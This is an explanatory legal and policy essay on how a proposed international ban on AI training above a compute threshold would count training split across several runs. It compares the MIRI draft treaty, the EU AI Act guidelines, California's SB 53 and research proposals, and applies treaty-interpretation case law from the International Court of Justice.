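# When several AI training runs count as one under a treaty limit

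## What would a treaty limit on AI training count, and what would it miss?

A treaty limit on AI training is a proposed rule of international law under which states would ban the training of any AI model that takes more than a fixed amount of computation, called a threshold. Researchers have drafted such limits since 2023, mostly because they fear that a far more capable AI could escape human control. They measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip carries out. The fullest draft applies the threshold to a "training run", but a developer can do the same work in several runs that are each below the threshold. This creates a legal difficulty, because somebody has to decide whether to aggregate the runs, which means adding up their computation and comparing the total with the threshold.

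No treaty with such a limit is in force. A limit would mean little without the United States and China, and their summit in Washington in September 2026 ended with no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). The two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and to open a channel for AI incidents (ABC News 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side had explained how, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

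The United Nations is at a similar stage. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported from a summit in Barbados. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), states could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council the next day that states needed common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify risks. A cap on training could become one of those baselines, but none of these steps sets an amount of computation, so any account of how a cap would work has to rely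 on draft texts and analogies from other law.

### How training works and what a FLOP count measures

A large AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the parameters. The computer takes a stretch of text, runs the model to predict the next token (a word or part of one), measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

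Developers begin with pre-training, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns general patterns from a huge and varied dataset. Post-training is any training after that, such as fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. A developer can also give an existing model more large-scale training on general data. This continued pretraining is awkward to define in law because it resembles pre-training but happens when post-training would.

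During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters from which training can resume. This is mainly because chips break and power fails. A run that lasts for months will normally stop and restart more than once, so an interruption is poor evidence that one run has ended and another has begun.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Even if the teacher needed an enormous training run, the student can often gain a good part of its ability in a much smaller one, because it learns from answers the teacher has already produced.

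For the language models that dominate the field, engineers estimate the computation of a training run with a rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 1 trillion tokens therefore needs roughly 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula doesn't define where a run starts or ends. If the developer trains on half of the tokens in March and the other half in June, each half takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the total for the model is still 6 × 10^22.

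Any danger from an AI model lies in what it can do, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, would prefer a limit on capabilities. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by MIRI's governance team, explains why the team settled for a limit on training computation. Developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then it may be too late. But they can estimate a run's computation before it starts, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips. More computation also tends to produce a more capable model.

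The tendency is loose, partly because better data and algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year. The effect of post-training computation is also less well understood than that of pre-training computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) records a dispute over whether a threshold should cover pre-training alone or also post-training and the computation a model uses once in service.

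The two reasons for using computation as a proxy suggest different ways to count split training. If computation matters because it stands in for ability, a treaty should count all the computation that went into a model, however many runs it took. If it matters because inspectors can check it in advance, the natural unit is the single job that a developer declares and a data centre carries out. MIRI wrote a rule about runs, which suits inspectors better.

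### The MIRI draft

That rule appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out fifteen articles with commentary. The agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China. An Executive Council would head the coalition, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration and treat its numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise.

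Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the "Strict Threshold", and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. A state must report any run above 10^22 FLOP beforehand, along with its code, its data and an estimate of its computation. The run may start only after American and Chinese inspectors on site have approved it in writing. The 6 × 10^22 FLOP example above would fall into this monitored band. Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without asking.

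These levels are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit. MIRI estimates that a run at the Strict Threshold would cost around a million dollars.

The limit's scope depends mostly on two definitions in Article II. A training run is "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", and the examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, large hyperparameter searches (trials of many settings to find good ones) and iterative self-play. Post-training is "a training run executed after a model's pre-training", and the term also covers any training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect. The commentary explains that older models are included because between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP existed by mid-2025, and many of their developers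 had released the parameters to the public. A treaty could not recall those copies, but a cap on post-training could stop people from building much further on them.

The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version of the text. Its Article II uses the same wording for both terms, but its approval procedure is looser. Under Article IV, the oversight body is taken to consent if it doesn't reply within thirty days, unless it gives notice that it needs longer. A developer who submitted a large project piece by piece might get some of the pieces approved without a reply.

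Neither version settles where one "computational process" stops and the next starts. Parts of the draft favour a wide reading. Under Article II, a hyperparameter search or a course of self-play can be a single training run, even though it consists of many smaller jobs. In their commentary on that article, Scher and colleagues describe the thresholds as limits on "the total operations used to train an AI", which is a count per model. Article XV, on withdrawal, refers to "systems above the Agreement thresholds", and placing a system above a threshold requires totalling the computation behind it. But the ban itself applies to a run. The draft's only precise counting rule is for number formats. It counts FLOP either as operations at half precision (16 bits per number) or at face value, whichever is higher. The draft has no equivalent rule for adding runs together.

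### Where other proposals draw the line

Other authors would set the threshold for prohibition much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them, and four name a level of computation above which training would be illegal.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Separate rule for post-training |
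|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (the MIRI draft) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Ban above 10^23 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | None given |

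Earlier proposals used lower figures, mostly to trigger oversight, much as existing national and EU laws do. In the review by Scholefield and colleagues, the proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The review mentions only one numerical level for an outright ban, 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The missing rule on aggregation matters more when the limit is high, because a high limit is easier to get round by dividing training into several runs. Suppose a developer wants to put 5 × 10^27 FLOP into one model and each run counts separately. Five runs would be enough under a ban at 10^27 FLOP, but a ban at 10^24 FLOP would require at least five thousand, which would be hard to pass off as separate projects. A treaty with a high threshold therefore probably needs a rule on adding runs together more than the MIRI draft does.

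### Three cases

The clearest case is split training, in which a developer plans a model that would exceed the threshold but divides the training into several runs that each stay below it. The runs may happen in sequence, each starting from the previous run's checkpoint, or in parallel, with the developer combining the results at the end.

In the second case, the developer starts from a finished model, perhaps an old one or one that somebody else released, and trains it further. The new run may be small, but the resulting model is a product of both the old computation and the new.

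The third case is distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. The student's training run may fall far below the threshold even though the teacher's was far above it. The two models need not share any parameters, so a count that links runs through saved checkpoints would not connect them.

The MIRI draft handles some of these better than others. A developer might stop pre-training at 9 × 10^23 FLOP and later resume for another 9 × 10^23. If the second stage continues the same run, the total is 1.8 × 10^24, which exceeds the main limit. If pre-training was already over, the second stage counts as post-training and is nine times the lower limit that applies there. Having two thresholds is a strength here, because the developer exceeds one of them under either reading.

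A model can pass the Strict Threshold through a series of smaller post-training runs. After the same 9 × 10^23 FLOP of pre-training, five post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each would bring the total to 1.35 × 10^24, 35% above the threshold, without any single run exceeding its limit. A model from before the treaty can likewise start far above 10^24 FLOP and then receive one permitted addition after another. In distillation, the teacher's training optimised the teacher's parameters, so on the wording of Article II it belongs to a different AI's run from the student's.

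### The missing sentence

Drafters who expect evasion often add an anti-circumvention clause, which extends a prohibition to conduct arranged to fall just outside its wording. Scher and colleagues wrote one for chips. Their Article V requires states to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips in declared and monitored facilities. Its third paragraph adds that parties "do not disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips to evade this requirement". The second paragraph lets smaller groups of chips stay outside those facilities, provided nobody networks them into a larger cluster or moves them between sites to defeat monitoring.

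Article IV does not explicitly forbid a developer from splitting up a training run, although the next article forbids a state from breaking up a cluster to escape the chip rules. Counsel for an accused government would surely argue from this contrast that the drafters could forbid splitting when they wanted to. The argument has some force, but it would have more in a negotiated treaty than in an illustrative text that leaves much of the detail to future annexes.

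Several other provisions partly cover training done in instalments. Article VIII comes closest, since it restricts research on "training methods specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds in Article IV". But a developer who runs a familiar method in instalments has done no research, so the article would cover the training itself only on a strained reading. Article I obliges states not to permit activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, but it ties those activities to the ones "described in this Agreement", which refers back to Article IV.

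The draft lists no grounds on which inspectors must approve a run above 10^22 FLOP, so they could refuse the piece that would carry a model past 10^24. The Coalition Technical Body can also pause a whole class of runs if monitoring finds worrying capabilities. Runs in the monitored band may use only techniques from an approved list, and because the draft counts data generation among the methods for making advanced models, the Technical Body could probably keep some kinds of distillation off the list. These powers apply before or during training, and they don't settle how to judge a series of runs that inspectors approved one at a time. A developer with written approvals would have a decent defence.

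Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, and Article IV expressly grants a right to conduct them without oversight. A hundred runs just under that size would total nearly 10^24 FLOP. The main obstacle to doing this is the limits on hardware. Scher and colleagues calculate that the largest unmonitored cluster would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, and splitting the training into weekly runs would not make it faster. This practical protection weakens if chips go missing or algorithms improve.

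The remaining articles contain no rule on aggregation either. Those on chip production and chip use are meant to detect prohibited training, which is defined elsewhere. Article XIII allows the Technical Body to test models from declared runs. These tests could show that a model built in stages is more capable than its last run would suggest, but their stated use is to revise the thresholds. Articles III and XIV allow the Technical Body to change technical definitions, subject to a veto by any member of the Executive Council, so it could add a rule on aggregation once the problem had appeared. It is unclear whether the new rule could apply to runs that were already complete.

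Disputes would go first to the states themselves. Under Article XI, a government that suspects a breach notifies the other side, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If that fails, the Executive Council can adjudicate. The Council would begin with only the United States and China as members and takes its "proactive" decisions by consensus, so each could probably block a finding against itself. Negotiators might prefer a court, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, the main model for Article XI, also refers its parties to the International Court of Justice. Article XI lists what the Council may do after it finds a violation, from closer monitoring to a call for sanctions, but has no test for when several runs count as one.

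Small training runs that individually needed no permission could become grounds for an attack on a data centre if, added together, they exceed the Article IV limits. Under Article II, unauthorised development beyond those limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence. Article XII allows any party to respond to credible evidence of such a breach with cyber operations, the seizure of chips or, as a last resort, military strikes.

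## How do existing AI laws add up the computation behind a model?

The European Union and California impose legal duties on developers of AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, so both have had to decide which computation belongs to a model. Neither bans any training, but a developer above the threshold has to assess risks and report incidents. A mistake in the count therefore mostly means too much compliance work or too little. Under a treaty like the MIRI draft, the same mistake could lead to sanctions or worse. A tribunal would probably still look at these rules first, because they are the closest precedents for adding up a model's computation.

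### Four units of account

The total depends on what unit a rule counts computation for. The narrowest unit is a single computing job. Published estimates come close to this, since they typically cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and fine-tuning, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. A rule could instead count the model with all its updates, which would include post-training. Counting the model's lineage would also add the computation used to train any earlier model whose parameters the new one started from. Counting the developer's whole project would cover all the computation the developer used to get the result, including abandoned trials.

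Suppose a developer trains Model A with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A year later, it trains A's parameters further to make Model B, using 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP in two jobs of continued pretraining and then 1 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. While developing B, it also uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP on trials that it abandons and 5 × 10^23 FLOP to run a larger model, the teacher, which writes private training text for B. Training the teacher had taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

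| Unit of account | What goes into the sum | Total for Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Single job | The largest job for B | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Model with all its updates | All training of B after the developer loaded A | 8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Lineage | The same, plus the training of A | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Whole project | The same, plus the generated text and the abandoned trials | 1.55 × 10^25 FLOP |

Under a ban at 10^25 FLOP, Model B is legal if the treaty counts jobs or models and illegal if it counts lineages or projects. Including the teacher's own training would raise the project total to 4.55 × 10^25 FLOP. A project can also be smaller than a lineage. If another company had trained Model A, the developer's project would total 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, while the lineage would still total 1.2 × 10^25.

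### The EU's cumulative count

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to be in this class if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 FLOP. Because the amount is cumulative, training runs can't be counted one at a time. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the sum to all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation (using an AI model to produce training material) and fine-tuning.

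Neither provision defines when one model ends and another begins. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its "large pre-training run". Any later development by the same provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, both before and after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers distil, compress and merge models in ways that make it hard to distinguish one model from another.

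In the example, the developer could not exclude Model A's computation by renaming the continued version. It would have to count the lineage total even if the job of 5 × 10^24 FLOP were itself a large pre-training run that started a new lifecycle, because the guidelines' annex separately requires a provider to include the training behind any existing parameters it builds into a model, such as parameters used to initialise it. If a different company does the further training, another test applies, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets at one third of the original model's computation.

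The annex starts from a general rule that providers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer trains on private synthetic data, it must count the work of generating that data, including the samples it threw away. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten counts all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. Several things stay out of the sum:

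- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- safety tests and other evaluations that don't improve the model;
- experiments that helped only through the lessons people drew from them;
- the training of a teacher model used in distillation, and of auxiliary models such as those that score outputs during reinforcement learning.

For Model B, this gives 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP: the lineage total plus the private text.

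The guidelines are harder to follow on distillation. The annex leaves the teacher's training out of the student's total, even where teacher and student count as the same model. Yet a student that a provider distils from its own model looks like later development of that model, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the guidelines as counting the original model's computation for distilled versions. The two could be reconciled if a provider's own student shares the teacher's legal status, because they are one model, but the teacher's FLOP stay out of the student's total. A student made by another company would then get neither the teacher's legal status nor its FLOP.

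The European Commission also expects providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run and, if the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, to keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. A series of small updates can therefore take a model over the threshold years after its first training. This goes further than Recital 111, which refers only to work before deployment, and a provider could challenge it. The Commission's guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

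The EU's margin of error would be awkward in a treaty. Providers may choose how to estimate their computation as long as the result is accurate to within 30%, so a reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP could mean as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. This hardly matters in the EU, where crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the provider can try to rebut. Under a ban, somebody would have to decide whether a developer who reported in good faith had broken it.

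The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but apparently did not change how computation is counted. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists changes such as later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that undress people in images, but none to the counting of computation. The National Law Review reports that the rules for general-purpose models continue as planned. The current dispute is over how high the threshold should be. In April, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), tens of models were about to pass 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, though experts and governments had asked it to.

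### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations covers any training arithmetic that chips do in whole numbers. As under the EU's guidelines, the total must include both the original training run and later training, which SB 53 describes as any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed a year earlier, would have treated a sufficiently large fine-tune as a new model.

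For Model B, the Californian total is at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the state's threshold. This figure is a minimum because the statute lists what the sum must include but doesn't say the list is complete. A regulator could argue that the computation used to generate private training data also counts. The definition doesn't mention distillation, unlike the one that New York's legislature passed in 2025.

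SB 53, however, places its duties on a "frontier developer", and whether a company qualifies depends on how much computation it has itself used or intends to use. Suppose three unrelated companies train the same model in turn, with 4 × 10^25 operations each. The model ends up at 1.2 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model, but none of the three has used enough to be a frontier developer. This is a sensible way for a state law about corporate transparency to spare small firms that fine-tune somebody else's large model, but it would be a serious gap in a treaty, at least if the companies were working together.

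The United States has no federal rule for adding up the computation behind a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the first computation threshold anywhere, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts, but President Trump revoked it, and Congress has not enacted a counting rule.

### The Joint Research Centre study

The most detailed counting rules come from *Training Compute Thresholds* by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. They recommend including computation by default, because a list of named techniques would soon be out of date. In doubtful cases, they recommend counting computation that either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

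Erben and colleagues illustrate the second question with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. To choose each move in a practice game, it searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Adjusting the parameters on the resulting position took only about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the parameter updates would therefore have included about 0.2% of the computation. The positions were useful mainly for training that system at that stage, so they treat the search as part of its training.

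They would also have developers estimate the total by two methods. One is the formula from parameters and training tokens. The other multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed that they actually reached. In 23 cases where both figures were available, they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues propose taking the geometric mean, the square root of the product, which treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same proportion alike:

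C = √(C_hardware × C_parameters)

If the formula gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the chip records give 1.12 × 10^25, the mean is about 9.5 × 10^24. The model would fall below a limit of 10^25 even though the chip records put it above. That may be acceptable, since either figure could be wrong. But chip records include everything that ran on the machines, so the gap could be evidence that the developer left work out of the formula. The study suggests that regulators investigate large differences.

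A developer may skip detailed tracking of minor operations if together they make up less than 20% of the total. Because the limit applies to the combined amount, a developer can't split a large item into many small ones and drop each of them. Erben and colleagues defend the 20% level by arguing that it is close to the measurement error and that thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten. A treaty would need to consider this level carefully before copying it, because 20% of the main limit in the MIRI draft is 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice what the draft allows for a whole post-training run. Small amounts of computation can also matter a good deal. Erben and colleagues describe a round of preference training (teaching a model which of two answers people would favour) on Tülu 405B, an open model, that raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The round took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly five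 orders of magnitude less than the original training. Erben and colleagues would let regulators demand a count for such techniques however little computation they use.

Erben and colleagues would leave out the computation used to generate ordinary synthetic text, because other developers could reuse the text and auditors could hardly tell which model wrote it. They acknowledge that Recital 111 supports counting this computation, and the Commission's guidelines do count it for private data. When a teacher model supplies "soft labels", meaning its full set of probabilities for each answer, Erben and colleagues would count the computation used to run the teacher but not to train it. They would count the teacher's training only where teacher and student improve each other during training.

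The study's rules for combined models are directly relevant to training that a developer splits into parallel runs. When a developer merges several models into one set of parameters, the study counts any shared starting model once and adds the separate training of each branch. A starting model of 5 × 10^24 FLOP with two branches of 3 × 10^24 FLOP each gives a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer instead places the models side by side in a "mixture of experts", an architecture that activates only some of its parts for each token, the study recommends counting only the largest component. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP, while simple addition would give 10^26.

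Erben and colleagues argue that such a combination mostly draws on abilities its parts already have. They concede that a developer could use the rule to hide computation, and suggest that regulators revisit it if anyone does. Taking that risk is reasonable for a disclosure law, but it looks like a mistake for a treaty, because the parties would learn of the abuse only after somebody had built the prohibited model. The European Commission didn't adopt the idea, and its annex adds up the computation behind all the parameters that a provider combines.

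### Adding the teacher

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines the sum more broadly than either the Commission or the Joint Research Centre study. He counts every digital computation whose result could have changed the model, including the preparation of its data. If another AI model produced some of that data, that model's training counts as well. A distilled model's total therefore includes the computation used to train its teacher. He excludes trials that people looked at and rejected.

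Applied to Model B, the four rules give these totals, in units of 10^24 FLOP:

| Rule | Training of A and B | Private synthetic text | Teacher's training | Abandoned trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 12 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | At least 12 |
| Erben and colleagues | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| European Commission | 12 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Aguirre | 12 | 0.5 | 30 | 0 | 42.5 |

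The first three differ by about 4%, less than the error in the estimates. Only the treatment of the teacher makes a large difference, more than tripling the total.

The sources that give abandoned trials a zero may disagree when a program, rather than a person, picks the winner. Erben and colleagues exclude discarded branches because nothing from them remains in the final parameters. Aguirre's exclusion depends on human judgement, so his causal test would presumably count the losing trials if a program ran a thousand and picked the winner itself. The Commission's wording also favours counting them, since it exempts only work that helped through lessons people learnt. The MIRI draft counts a large hyperparameter search whether a person or a program picks the winner.

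### Does full counting ever stop?

One objection to Aguirre's approach is that the counting has no natural end. The teacher model was probably trained on the outputs of older models, which were trained on the outputs of still older ones, and the public web contains a lot of AI-generated text. If every influence counts, even a small university model's total might include a share of the computation from most of the large training runs in history.

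The objection applies only to computation that reaches a model through its data. Counting a lineage through its parameters eventually ends, because every chain of checkpoints starts with a model whose parameters were random numbers. The Californian and EU rules can therefore include Model A without requiring an endless count.

Even when the sum includes every ancestor of a model, the ancestors can add little while models are growing quickly. Erben and colleagues estimate that training computation for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If each model learned from one predecessor trained with a quarter as much computation, all the ancestors together would add 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, which never exceeds one third of the computation used to train the newest model itself.

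A treaty would end that growth, though, and full counting would then put models over the limit even if each one's own training stayed under it. Suppose every model takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under a ban at 10^25, and each learns partly from the one before. The second model's total is 1.8 × 10^25 and the tenth's is 9 × 10^25, although each used the same amount of computation. Developers could never use one model of this size to help train another. Some supporters of a ban might welcome this, but it is a much stricter rule than a limit on training runs, and negotiators would have to adopt it openly.

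A rule that counts the computation behind teacher models needs a cut-off. Aguirre stops counting where a person has significantly changed the material. This fits his concern with chains of machines improving machines, but a tribunal would have to decide how much editing is significant for datasets of billions of words. The European Commission excludes publicly accessible data, because synthetic text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. This rule is easy to apply, but a developer could exploit it by publishing its synthetic data, which would remove the computation used to generate that data from the total.

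Erben and colleagues argue that even with complete records of every auxiliary model, it would be exceptionally hard to work out how much of a teacher's computation turned into better data for the student. Under the full sum, a student that learned from a thousand of the teacher's answers would have the same 3 × 10^25 FLOP added as one that learned from a billion. This is a good reason to doubt that the sum measures ability, and it suggests that a treaty should include a teacher's training only if the student made some minimum use of the teacher. The treaty could then count only the immediate teacher, not the teacher's own teachers. This cutoff would be arbitrary, but so is the compute threshold, and inspectors could apply it if developers had to record which models produced their training data.

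## May a tribunal add runs together when the treaty does not say so?

Regulators in the EU and California can add up a model's computation because their rules require it. A treaty like the MIRI draft gives a tribunal no such rule, and the tribunal couldn't adopt the EU's method merely because it is sensible. States are bound only by what they have agreed to and by general international law. The tribunal would have to find a rule on aggregation in one of these, and the treaty's text is the more promising source.

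### How far the words "training run" stretch

The rules for reading treaties come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). Article 26 requires states to perform their treaties in good faith. Article 31 requires a tribunal to interpret a treaty in good faith too, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The tribunal can't skip the words and go straight to the purpose, but it shouldn't choose a dictionary meaning that defeats the purpose. The United States has never ratified the Convention, but that would matter little because these rules also bind states as customary international law. The International Court of Justice applied them to an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua in *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), although Nicaragua had not joined the Convention.

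The San Juan River belongs to Nicaragua, but the 1858 treaty gives Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua took this phrase to mean carrying goods for sale. Costa Rica wanted it to cover almost any dealings between people, including trips by officials to riverside villages. The Court read it as "for the purposes of commerce", which covers transporting paying tourists but does not cover police patrols.

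Applying the same method to the MIRI draft gives some support for adding runs together. In ordinary usage, a job that stops when a chip fails and restarts from a checkpoint is still one run, while two jobs a year apart with different aims are two runs. The draft's definition, a computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, fits a planned series of jobs about as well as a single job. The draft's purpose of preventing superintelligence favours counting such a series as one run.

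The accused state would rely on context, especially the contrast with Article V, which forbids breaking up groups of chips. The International Court of Justice gave some weight to a similar contrast. An unratified 1857 treaty between the same two countries had used the phrase "artículos de comercio" (articles of commerce), and the judges inferred from the change of wording that the states meant something different in 1858. But they used this inference only to support a reading that the grammar of the sentence already required.

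The Court rejected Costa Rica's reading because it would have covered virtually all navigation and left the words about commerce with almost no effect. A tribunal would face the same problem if it counted a model's whole lineage under the MIRI draft. The draft allows post-training runs of up to 10^23 FLOP, even on older models already above 10^24 FLOP. If all the earlier computation counted towards the main limit, any further training of those models would be illegal and the allowance would have no effect for them.

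The tribunal could avoid this by adding runs together more modestly, holding that one planned piece of training remains one run however many jobs the developer divides it into, and leaving out computation from before the plan. Five post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each that a developer planned together would then count as one run of 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, four and a half times the limit. The tribunal probably could not interpret the draft's present wording more broadly than this.

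An accuser could also ask the tribunal to infer a rule that the treaty doesn't state. The Costa Rican villagers used the river to take children to school and to reach a doctor. This wasn't commerce, so the navigation clause didn't protect it. The judges still inferred a minimal right of navigation from the treaty as a whole, because they held that the two governments could not have meant to cut the villagers off when they drew the border along the bank. By the same reasoning, no government would knowingly accept a limit on training that developers could escape by pausing at a checkpoint.

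But the judges inferred only what the villagers needed for normal life, and they could draw on the known history of the place. The accuser's argument would be much weaker if the negotiators had discussed splitting and chosen not to cover it, for example by rejecting an aggregation clause. Article 32 of the Vienna Convention lets a tribunal consult the negotiating record to confirm a reading or resolve an ambiguity.

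The accused state could argue, as Nicaragua did, that a tribunal should read any limit on sovereignty narrowly. The Court agreed that nobody should presume such limits, but it held that a limit in a treaty should be interpreted like any other provision. The argument therefore fails as a general rule, though a weaker form may still apply where a finding of breach could expose a state to attack, as it could under the MIRI draft. Judges would probably want fairly clear words in the treaty before making such a finding.

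The meaning of "training run" could also change after signature. When states use a generic term in a treaty of long or unlimited duration, the Court presumes that they intended its meaning to change over time, so it gave "commerce" its present-day meaning. "Training run" is also generic, and if developers replaced separate runs with continuous training, the term could come to cover that too.

The parties' conduct can also change what the treaty means, because consistent practice may amount to a tacit agreement. The inspectors' first few approvals of linked runs could therefore matter more than anything in the drafters' commentary. If American and Chinese inspectors approved linked runs one by one for three years, a tribunal would find it hard to add them together in the fourth, but if they had totalled the runs from the start, the reading that counts them together would soon be secure.

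### Breaches made up of several acts

General international law has a rule for wrongs that consist of many acts. It is in Article 15 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law. Under Article 15, a state can commit a breach through a series of actions or omissions "defined in aggregate as wrongful" (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). The breach occurs when an act, taken together with the others, is enough to make up the wrong. It then covers the whole period from the first act onwards.

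The word "defined" limits Article 15 to a series of acts that another rule already treats as wrongful, even though the article appears to fit split training. Apartheid is a standard example, because the law prohibits the system as well as the separate acts of discrimination. Article 15 determines when such a breach occurs and how long it lasts, but it doesn't make ten lawful acts unlawful when taken together.

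Article 15 would therefore help an accuser under a treaty that limited cumulative compute, but it would do very little under one that limited each run. Suppose a treaty capped the cumulative compute behind any model at 10^25 FLOP, and a state let a company train a model in three stages of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The breach would occur during the third stage, when the total passes 10^25, but it would date back to the start of the first. The earlier date could affect the remedy, because a state must, as far as possible, restore the situation that existed before its wrong. The accuser could therefore ask for the deletion of the checkpoints from all three stages, not only the finished model. The state's wrong would be a series of omissions, since the treaty requires it to prevent such training and the company isn't a party.

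### Good faith and the abuse of a right

An International Court of Justice ruling makes it hard for an accuser without a helpful treaty text to argue that a state fails to perform the treaty in good faith if it lets developers split up a prohibited run. *Border and Transborder Armed Actions (Nicaragua v. Honduras)* (1988) arose from armed activities across the border between the two countries. Honduras objected that good faith prevented Nicaragua from suing until a regional peace process had ended. The Court answered that good faith governs how states create and perform obligations but is "not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist", in a paragraph reprinted in Trans-Lex's *ICJ Nicaragua v Honduras, Rec. 1998, 69* (1988). The Court also rejected Honduras's objection that Nicaragua had artificially divided one Central American conflict into separate lawsuits.

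A tribunal can therefore use good faith to interpret a limit on runs, but not to add a limit on totals. This hurts the accuser less if "training run" can have the wider meaning, because good faith is then a reason to prefer that meaning. If the treaty defined a run as one uninterrupted job on one cluster, good faith would not be enough to override the definition.

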